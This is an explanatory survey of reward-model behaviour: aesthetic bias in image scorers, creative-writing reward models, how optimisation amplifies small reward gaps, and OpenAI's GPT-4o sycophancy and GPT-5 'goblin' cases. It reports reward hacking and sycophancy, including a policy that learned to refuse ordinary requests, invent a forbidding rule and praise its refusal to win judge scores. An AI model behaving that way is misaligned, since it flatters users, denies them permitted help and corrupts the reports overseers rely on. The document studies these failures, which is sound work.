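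Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence that a preference can pass from a judge to a policy through scores alone. They gave a language-model judge a favourite animal and had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers that a small policy wrote. In 17 of 46 valid experiments, the policy's own preference moved measurably towards that animal. The shifts were very small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and the policy's answers barely changed. They detected no transfer when the judge and the policy came from different model families. A trained reward model might behave differently, because their judge was prompted or tuned to have the preference and its reward was the probability it gave to the text.

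A more direct experiment would train two copies of one policy, one against a Gemma-based reward model and the other against a Llama-based one, with both reward models trained on the same preference pairs. People could then compare how the two policies write about careers, families or politics when the prompt doesn't ask for a one-word answer.

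## Aesthetic taste in reward models for images and creative writing

A reward model that favours lists or long answers has learned something irrelevant to a request for a date or a diagnosis. But style is much of what people are choosing between when they compare paintings or short stories, so a reward model for pictures needs taste to be useful. It can still fail by learning the wrong people's taste, or by letting that taste override what the user asked for.

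### How image scorers are built and whose choices they learn

An image reward model, usually called a preference scorer, works much like a reward model for text. The first widely used scorers date from 2023 and 2024. PickScore, MPS and the early versions of HPS (Human Preference Score) start from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. ImageReward starts from BLIP, a similar network. Developers then train each network on people's choices between images made from the same prompt.

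*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the newest in the series, starts from a larger model that reads both images and text. It gives each image a mean score and a spread, then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the spreads of the two images being compared. This is meant to limit the damage from doubtful labels.

Each scorer's raters received different instructions. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that the site that supplied PickScore's data told users to click the image they personally preferred. The HPS instructions combined aesthetic appeal with image quality and fit to the prompt. ImageReward's raters ranked images by fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, so they had the least reason to rely on their own taste.

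The raters also differ. PickScore learned from about 5,000 users who judged images made from their own prompts. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes its annotators as average people without training in art appreciation. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 57 of these annotators.

Annotators for HPSv3 qualified by agreeing with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 of them judged each pair, and the developers trained only on pairs with very high agreement. For the real photographs in the dataset, the developers had already kept only the top 10% in each category by an automatic aesthetic score. So the taste built into that score shaped the data before the annotators saw it, and the agreement filter then removed most of their disagreements. The developers also added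 choices that Midjourney users had made between their own images.

### Conventional beauty

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, an older model that scores images without using the prompt, helped select the training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. It learned from ratings by users of an English-language photography contest site and by volunteers interested in AI art. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran it on 81,444 artworks for *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* and counted how many scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, 208 passed, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí.

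They also scored the collection of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, where no African, Islamic or Egyptian work passed. This result is harder to interpret, because many museum images show three-dimensional objects and the predictor gives flat pictures higher scores. Japanese woodblock prints scored well.

Mannering and colleagues tested the newer scorers on faces by editing 100 portraits to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, such as blond hair or a pointed nose, which gave 16,000 images. With the neutral caption "a photo of a face", attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. CLIP, which several of these scorers start from, didn't show this pattern, so the taste probably comes from the preference data. Editing can leave flaws that also affect scores, but HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness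 on unedited photographs too (0.35).

A scorer that favours attractive faces may be faithfully reproducing its raters' choices. In the same paper, 47 people ranked sets of four faces. They were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The analysis compared only the real ones, which should be about equally realistic. People gave higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when told to judge image fidelity and quality, and the effect was larger when they were told to follow their aesthetic preference. Under the fidelity instruction, this violates premise 1, that raters apply the developer's stated values, but under the aesthetic instruction it's what the developer asked for.

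The taste is much harder to defend when the prompt rules it out. Mannering and colleagues asked three open image generators for "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted each image's starting noise over 20 steps to raise its HPSv2.1 score. On a classifier that rates attractiveness from 0 to 1, the average for PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The average for SDXL-Turbo, which hadn't followed the prompt well to begin with, rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

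Newer commercial generators may share this taste less strongly. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compared generated faces with ordinary photographs, using prompts that didn't mention looks. Across 27 systems, generated faces scored 0.43 to 1.23 standard deviations higher for beauty, depending on the automatic measure. But the gap fell from 0.88 to 0.36 between versions 6 and 8 of Midjourney, and three recent commercial systems showed no gap or a negative one. The developers' reward models are private, so the cause of the change is unknown.

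### When the user asks for something ugly

Artists sometimes want blur, clashing colours or a miserable face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, give an example in which the prompt asks for rough smudges and broken-looking objects. They compare two images, one generated from an ordinary caption of the same scene and one that follows the request. HPSv3 scores both against the request:

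| Image | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, attractive version | 10.43 |
| Smudged version that the user asked for | 6.50 |

The ordinary image scores 3.93 points higher than the smudged one. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, about 98% of people would be predicted to choose the ordinary image *for this prompt*. HPSv3's own formula allows for uncertainty and would give a less extreme figure. If we treat the score as the sum of two parts, one for how well the image fits the prompt and one for how good it looks, the smudged image loses 3.93 points more on looks than it gains on fit.

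If a generator makes 16 images for this prompt, and 15 follow it but one comes out clean and pretty instead, best-of-n sampling with scores like these will give the user the pretty one.

This probably happens because few prompts in the training data ask for ugly images. When both images in a pair are meant to be attractive, the better-looking one usually deserves to win, so the labels contain few examples where looks shouldn't count. If so, this is mainly a failure of premise 4, because requests for ugliness are unlike the training data.

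To measure how common the problem is, Guo and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 300 image captions so that each requested two to four features that raters normally mark down, in areas such as lighting, colour and detail. Several generators then made an image from each version of the caption. A large vision-language model judged which of the two images better fitted the rewritten caption, and its judgements agreed well with human ratings (0.80, where 1 is perfect). Each scorer then had to pick the better-fitting image.

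| Scorer | Whose choices it learned | Picked the better-fitting image | Correlation with attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Users, for their own prompts | 85% | 0.64 |
| HPS, first version | Users | 84% | – |
| ImageReward | Annotators | 76% | 0.30 |
| MPS | Annotators | 71% | 0.49 |
| HPSv2.1 | Annotators | 57% | 0.68 |
| HPSv3 | Annotators and Midjourney users | 38% | 0.52 |

(The last column comes from Mannering and colleagues' edited portraits.)

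CLIP picked the better-fitting image 91% of the time and BLIP 97%, so difficulty in understanding the prompts can't explain the low scores. The comparison slightly favors CLIP and BLIP, because the deliberately ugly image was nearly always the right answer, which gives an advantage to a scorer with no aesthetic taste.

PickScore has one of the strongest tastes for attractive faces when the prompt is neutral, but when the prompt asks for something else, it usually scores the matching image higher. A strong default taste therefore doesn't necessarily stop a scorer from following requests. The two scorers trained mainly on users' preferences were the best at following them. This may be because people who wrote the prompt care more than annotators do about whether the image matches it, but a comparison of six scorers that differ in many other ways can't establish this.

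HPSv3 did no better with emotions. Guo and colleagues edited images of happy people to look sad, angry or afraid, and tried to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 gave the angry version the higher score only 19% of the time. The figure was 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP's figures were 96% for anger, 79% for fear and 95% for sadness.

They also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as motion blur or film grain, and generated a clean image of each subject from a caption that omitted the effect. Even when the prompt specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average. Part of that gap could come from HPSv3 scoring AI-generated images higher than photographs in general, but the researchers report that the gap remained large when they compared only generated images.

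Their most striking example is weaker evidence because it relies on scores for different prompts, which can't be compared directly. Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.23 on HPSv3, while polished AI images often score 10 to 15.

### Reward models for creative writing

For fiction, researchers have mostly asked the simpler question of whether a reward model can predict which story readers will like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories written for the same prompt on a Reddit forum. They kept only pairs in which one story had clearly more upvotes and had been posted later, so that its lead didn't come from having more time to collect votes. The longer story won in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

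On 2,480 such pairs, reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum chose the winner 78% of the time. The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model, was right 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry and generative reward models were equally accurate, but training the generative model to reason before giving its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%.

The result carried over only partly to new stories. Language models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and people compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. They chose the higher-scored story 57% of the time and the lower-scored one 41%, a small margin given that the pair had the highest and lowest scores out of 64. Upvotes also reflect the forum's habits, and Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated.

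General-purpose reward models do much worse. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of AI-written pieces in English and Chinese, excluding pieces with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators scored each piece for creativity. Four ordinary reward models, including two from Skywork, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, hardly better than guessing. LLM judges averaged 53.9%.

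The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that figure belongs to one model in one language. The three generative models averaged about 65% across both languages. Some other details also call for caution:

- The preferred English pieces varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so the matching was loose.
- Two different reward models have almost identical English results in every genre, which may be a copying error.
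- Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so the dramatic swings in that genre (from 18% to 82% among the ordinary models) probably rest on 11 pairs.

The two benchmarks' results are compatible because LitBench's models learned from the same community whose votes they had to predict, while the Skywork models learned mostly from math problems and general chat. Reward models seem able to learn literary taste fairly well, but they don't acquire it by learning to recognize helpful answers.

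A reward model can also learn from experts. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained small models on paragraphs by language models that professional writers had edited, treating each edited version as better than the original. They tested the best one on five sets of comparisons:

| What the pairs compare | Judges | Trained on expert edits | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
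| Human writing with AI writing | Experts | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| Longer stories, human and AI | Experts | 80.6% | 68.1% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% | 54.2% |
| Two human writers | Experts | 67.3% | 34.0% |
| Chatbot responses | Crowd | 51.0% | 55.8% |

The expert-trained model averages 74%, but the first row inflates that figure. A commercial detector of AI text, which does not judge quality, scored 100% on that row. Without it, the expert-trained model averages about 68% and Skywork about 53%.

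In a separate test, nine professional writers agreed with the model's ranking of new AI drafts and revisions 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. In a less favourable outside check, *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that the model's scores correlated only weakly (0.15 to 0.25) with people's judgements of whether a text was "slop".

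The last row of the table suggests that experts and the crowd want different things. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Language models and writers trained in graduate programmes both imitated 50 acclaimed authors, and judges compared the results without knowing which was which. When the language models had only a prompt, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases, while lay judges preferred the AI version. Lay judges tended to praise flow and clarity, whereas experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives.

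*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports a similar split. Novelty scores predicted both groups' preferences, but scores for how well expressions work in context predicted only the crowd's.

### Whether an average taste can stand for many

Developers have a practical reason to teach a model an average taste, because most prompts don't specify a style and the model needs a default. Fein and colleagues add that tastes in art partly converge, since writing programmes assign much the same books and expert writers largely agree when they rank poems.

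The opposing argument is that an average of several people's tastes may match none of them. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) gives the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A model trained on both users' choices may please neither of them, even if a model could please either one alone.

Averaging ratings can favour a compromise. Suppose ten people rate two images on a ten-point scale. All of them give the first a 6, while five give the second a 9 and five give it a 2. The first image has the higher average, 6 against 5.5, even though half the people strongly prefer the second. Reward models trained on comparisons implicitly rank outputs by Borda count, which can also favour a compromise over what a majority wants.

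In real data, averaging seems to disadvantage unusual work in particular. Taylor and colleagues point out that on the photography site used to train the LAION predictor, the pictures that divided voters most tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only each picture's average score. HPSv3 goes further by filtering out pairs on which annotators disagreed. Guo and colleagues object that such a scorer represents an imaginary average person, though they accept general taste as a default and object mainly when it overrides an explicit request.

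Using expert raters replaces one taste with another. This is reasonable if the developer wants to satisfy editors, but the model trained on expert edits predicted the crowd's choices no better than chance. Expert taste also isn't a fixed standard. After language models were trained on an author's complete works, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time, and some said in interviews that they no longer trusted their own judgement. HPSv3 did worst on requests for unconventional images despite its screening against professional artists.

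Some developers openly tune a model to a single taste. Krea, an AI image company, tuned a generator to its own team's preferences, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes the result as an "opinionated" model that avoids the oversaturated "AI look". The model followed requests for unconventional images better than the other Flux models that Guo and colleagues tested. But it also started from a less heavily tuned version of Flux, so the choice of taste may not be the reason.

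Personal reward models are meant to predict what one individual will like. Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images, with 15 people rating each image. Their model uses a person's age, gender and similar details, along with a few of that person's past ratings. For people not included in training, it correctly predicted which of two images they would rate higher in 66.3% of cases, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. When predicting average ratings, its advantage was only about 0.3 points, so most of the two-point gain probably comes from the information about each person, though the gain is small for the extra data.

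*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) instead has a model write out a user's likely criteria from a few earlier choices and then apply them to new images. Neither method guarantees that the model will follow an unusual request, such as a bleak book cover for someone who nearly always likes bright, cheerful pictures.

Mannering and colleagues propose that attractiveness should affect an image's score only when the prompt asks for it. More detailed prompts already help somewhat. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each edited portrait, the link between attractiveness and score generally weakened, and for ImageReward it disappeared.

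Adding a second reward for matching the prompt may not be enough to make a model follow unconventional prompts. DanceFlux, another version of Flux, was trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores together. In about 64% of cases, its image for the unconventional prompt matched that prompt no better than its ordinary image did.

Google's Nano Banana shows that a generator can produce conventional images by default and still produce unconventional ones on request. Guo and colleagues report that its ordinary images averaged about 12.1 on HPSv3, close to the 12.2 of the standard Flux model. When the prompt asked for something unconventional, Nano Banana's score against the original caption fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.2 for standard Flux and 1.1 for DanceFlux.

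## How optimisation enlarges a small difference in reward

During training, a reward model may score unfamiliar responses for reasons other than the raters', which would violate premise 4. But a policy can drift even when the premise holds. If a reward model has correctly learned that people slightly prefer a stylistic habit, training can make the policy show that habit in most of its responses.

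### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight $b$, training tries to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. Fix one prompt. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so every response must have the same marginal value:

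$$r(y) - b\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) = \text{constant}.$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/b}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

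When we divide the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. If one response scores $g$ higher, training multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{g/b}$. Suppose a habit, such as closing with an offer of more help, appears in 1% of responses and earns 0.5 extra reward. With $b = 0.1$, training multiplies its odds by $e^5$, about 148, from 1:99 to 148:99, so it appears in about 60% of responses. If the habit earns only 0.1 extra, its odds rise 2.7-fold and it appears in about 2.7% of responses.

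| Extra reward | Raters predicted to prefer it | Frequency at b = 1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 1.5% | 6.9% | 36% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% | 11% | 60% | 99.6% |

The second column uses the Bradley–Terry formula. At $b = 0.05$, a habit that 38% of raters would vote against ends up in nearly every response. OpenAI has described a taste spreading in a similar way in released models.

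The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so the highest-scoring tokens that Christian and colleagues found may not appear in a trained policy's responses. If a word has a starting probability of one in a trillion, a 148-fold increase raises it to only about one in seven billion.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes that responses with and without the habit otherwise earn equal reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact result without that assumption. Training multiplies the habit's odds by the average of $e^{r/b}$ among responses that have it, divided by the same average among those that don't.

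The highest scores dominate an average of exponentials. Suppose the habit lowers the reward by 0.1 in 95% of the responses that contain it and raises it by 0.5 in the other 5%. The habit lowers the reward by 0.07 on average, but at $b = 0.1$ its odds still rise almost eightfold and it appears in 7% of responses. At $b = 1$ it becomes slightly rarer. Someone who measured only the average difference would wrongly expect strong optimisation to make the habit rarer.

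In practice, the average reward seems to be a fair guide to which behaviour optimisation will amplify. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one, and had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made agreement more frequent as n grew, and on the others it made agreement rarer. The researchers had instructed a model to agree or correct, so the 30–40% may not carry over to responses that a policy writes without such instructions.

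The example also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which it often doesn't. In one of the experiments described below, $b$ was 0.0001. A gap of 0.5 would then multiply the odds by $e^{5000}$, and the optimal policy would almost always write its top-scoring response. The number of training steps limits such a run long before the penalty does. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compared several methods with the theoretical best on safety and summarisation tasks. Best-of-n came close, while PPO, GRPO and DPO gained much less reward for the same KL divergence. The policies trained with those three methods may still have changed a lot from the starting model, in ways that added little reward.

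GRPO can also give a small gap in reward the same effect as a large one. In the common version, used in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight has the habit and all eight would otherwise score the same, GRPO reinforces that response equally whether the habit adds 0.5 or 0.1 to its score. The size of the gap matters only when scores in the group also vary for other reasons.

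### The best of several responses

Best-of-n sampling has no $b$, and the number of samples sets the pressure. Suppose 10% of a model's responses have some feature, and a response with it always outscores one without it. The user sees a response without the feature only if all 16 samples lack it, so the feature appears with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81.$$

"Always" is a strong assumption. If the feature had no effect on the score, its frequency would stay at 10%, and a real taste would put it between 10% and 81%. Best-of-n also has a ceiling that training lacks, because it can't make a feature more than n times as frequent. A habit in 1% of samples reaches at most 15% with 16 samples, however much it raises the score.

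### When quality starts to fall

So far the reward for the habit has stayed fixed. Premise 4 fails when the policy moves to responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

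The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. For best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality fell later and more slowly.

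The fall in true quality requires proxy errors that get worse as responses move away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a policy that keeps lengthening its answers after extra length stops improving them. Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent improvement is real and quality keeps rising.

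Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the results but did not remove the decline. Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and training judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate it. When the trained judge scored without first reasoning, every policy trained against it ended up with high scores from that judge and poor ones from the gold judge. With larger trained judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later.

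The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but couldn't give a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In the simplest reading, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about a quarter. A plain logarithm fits some of their data equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They also used best-of-n and reweighted samples and didn't train a policy.

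In all these experiments the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues note that a mismatch between labels and what people really want would add further error, which their setup leaves out. The curves therefore show what happens when premises 3 and 4 fail and premises 1 and 2 hold.

### Whether a KL penalty or early stopping contains the effect

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in total, but changing one habit takes very little movement. Taking the habit from 1% to 60% in the worked example requires about 2.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Aouad and colleagues' rule would allow on the order of $\ln 300{,}000$, or 12.6 nats, for their largest dataset. A KL budget that protects overall quality can therefore leave plenty of room for a taste to spread. Gao and colleagues warned more generally in 2022 that small, well-targeted changes could substantially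 alter behaviour within a small KL budget.

They also found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. Quality depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it, although they thought this result might be sensitive to training settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that adding a penalty didn't prevent the decline either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that under a KL penalty a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward with no gain in real value if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this worst case may not apply to those models.

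A strong penalty can also make results worse. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), where the reward came from an automatic check, training without a penalty made the unwanted shortcut rarer. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent recipes for training reasoning have dropped the penalty altogether, and that the penalty never repairs the reward itself.

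Early stopping works if the developer can see when quality peaks, which requires a second judge that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues show that this is hard to arrange. When they trained judges to reason before scoring, using the gold judge's reasoning as examples, the gold judge's scores for the policy kept rising. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that one policy, built on Llama 3.1, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a note praising its refusal. It also scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the benchmark that showed progress for Rufus-Air, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A developer watching only the scores would have had no reason to stop training, though these judges are now old and newer ones may catch this trick.

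In tests on fixed responses, a 14-billion-parameter judge that used written rubrics but didn't reason agreed with the gold judge slightly more (89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect) than the reasoning judges did (85.9 and 89.3). Policies trained against it still ended with poor scores from the gold judge, which the tests had not predicted.

### Whether several reward models or fresh labels contain it

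Averaging several reward models helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose one of five reward models gives our habit 0.5 extra reward and the other four give it none. The average is then $b = 0.1$, and the habit reaches 2.7% instead of 60%. If all five give it 0.5 extra, averaging changes nothing.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found both outcomes in practice. They trained reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed more as a policy moved further from its starting point. Ensembles of five did better than single models, especially when each member came from a separate pretraining run. But all the members shared some tastes, and the policies exploited them. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats, and summaries grew too long when the reward was for quality. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved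 that averaging removes independent, unbiased errors but not shared ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure on school mathematics problems, where the average score from several evaluators kept rising as accuracy fell. Many open reward models share a base model or training data, so an ensemble of popular ones may offer less protection than its size suggests.

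Fresh labels address premise 4 more directly. The developer collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrains the reward model and repeats. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models, using a larger reward model instead of people to label the comparisons. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank each round, and shrank most when they kept the old comparisons with the new ones. The improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Policies that had already overoptimised were hard to correct, so restarting each round from the original model was safest.

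The starting point of each round also matters when the labels themselves contain a taste. If raters choose lists 60% of the time, new labels will reproduce the gap of 0.4. Suppose each round starts from the previous round's policy and measures the KL penalty from there. The exponents add, so two rounds at $b = 0.1$ have the same effect as one at $b = 0.05$, and a habit worth 0.4 rises from 1% to 36% after the first round and 97% after the second. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that resetting the penalty's reference point can keep the policy where the reward model is more accurate. Resetting therefore helps with the reward model's mistakes, but it also lets the policy further amplify a taste that raters do have.

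## Two documented cases: flattery in GPT-4o and creature words in GPT-5 models

OpenAI has published accounts of two unwanted habits in ChatGPT that it traced to training rewards. The first was flattery, which followed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The second was frequent mentions of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in the answers of several GPT-5 models. Outsiders can't inspect the rewards, so OpenAI is the only source for their role in these habits.

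### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

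The update combined changes involving user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data, among other changes. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

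An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.15 lower overall than a plain one, and each of three changes raises its score by 0.06. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.09 lower, so testing each change separately finds nothing wrong. With all three, it scores 0.03 higher, and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the weights of the signals or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data, so that data is a plausible cause, but nobody has isolated its effect. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

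The votes are also unusual preference data, because a user votes on a single answer, follows no guidelines and sees no alternative. During training the policy writes new answers that no user has voted on, so OpenAI presumably used a model to predict the votes, although it hasn't described one. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who enjoys being told that a bad plan is brilliant can vote at once, and the label never reflects how the plan turns out. This violates premise 2, that choices express the developer's stated values. OpenAI still considers the votes useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

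### Why the tests passed

Before a launch, OpenAI scores a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. These offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, explicitly discourages it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

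OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users. It compared their votes, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI had just added users' votes to the reward, so the model could be expected to do well on a test that counted votes. If the votes favoured flattery, flattery would raise both the reward in training and the score in the test.

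The problem showed up only in OpenAI's least formal check, the "vibe checks" in which experienced staff spend time talking to each new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company launched the model because users had responded well to it, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

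Press reports describe a clearer warning than OpenAI's account does. In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprinted New York Times investigation, four employees recall that users in the A/B test preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The technology site The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, writes that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway. If that is right, the vibe check worked and management overruled it, whereas in OpenAI's version the testers sensed a problem but hadn't identified it. In both versions, the company put users' measured preferences above its testers' doubts.

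OpenAI then changed its launch process so that problems with personality, reliability or deception can block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The company added sycophancy evaluations, planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It didn't say whether it had removed the thumbs signal. It also promised to let users choose from several default personalities, since no single default could suit ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

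### Creature words in GPT-5 models

ChatGPT later offered a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt described a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces the creature words to the reward the company used to train this personality.

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. At the time, the company didn't find this especially alarming.

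Gizmodo reports that by March 2026, when GPT-5.4 came out, some users were complaining of goblins in "almost every conversation". A second analysis found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which made the word about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. This concentration alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because asking any model for playful language could make it mention goblins more often.

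OpenAI next examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The company didn't give the number of datasets, but at least 21 are needed to produce this percentage (16 of 21). If the reward favoured neither version and each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more of 21 would favour the creature versions about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

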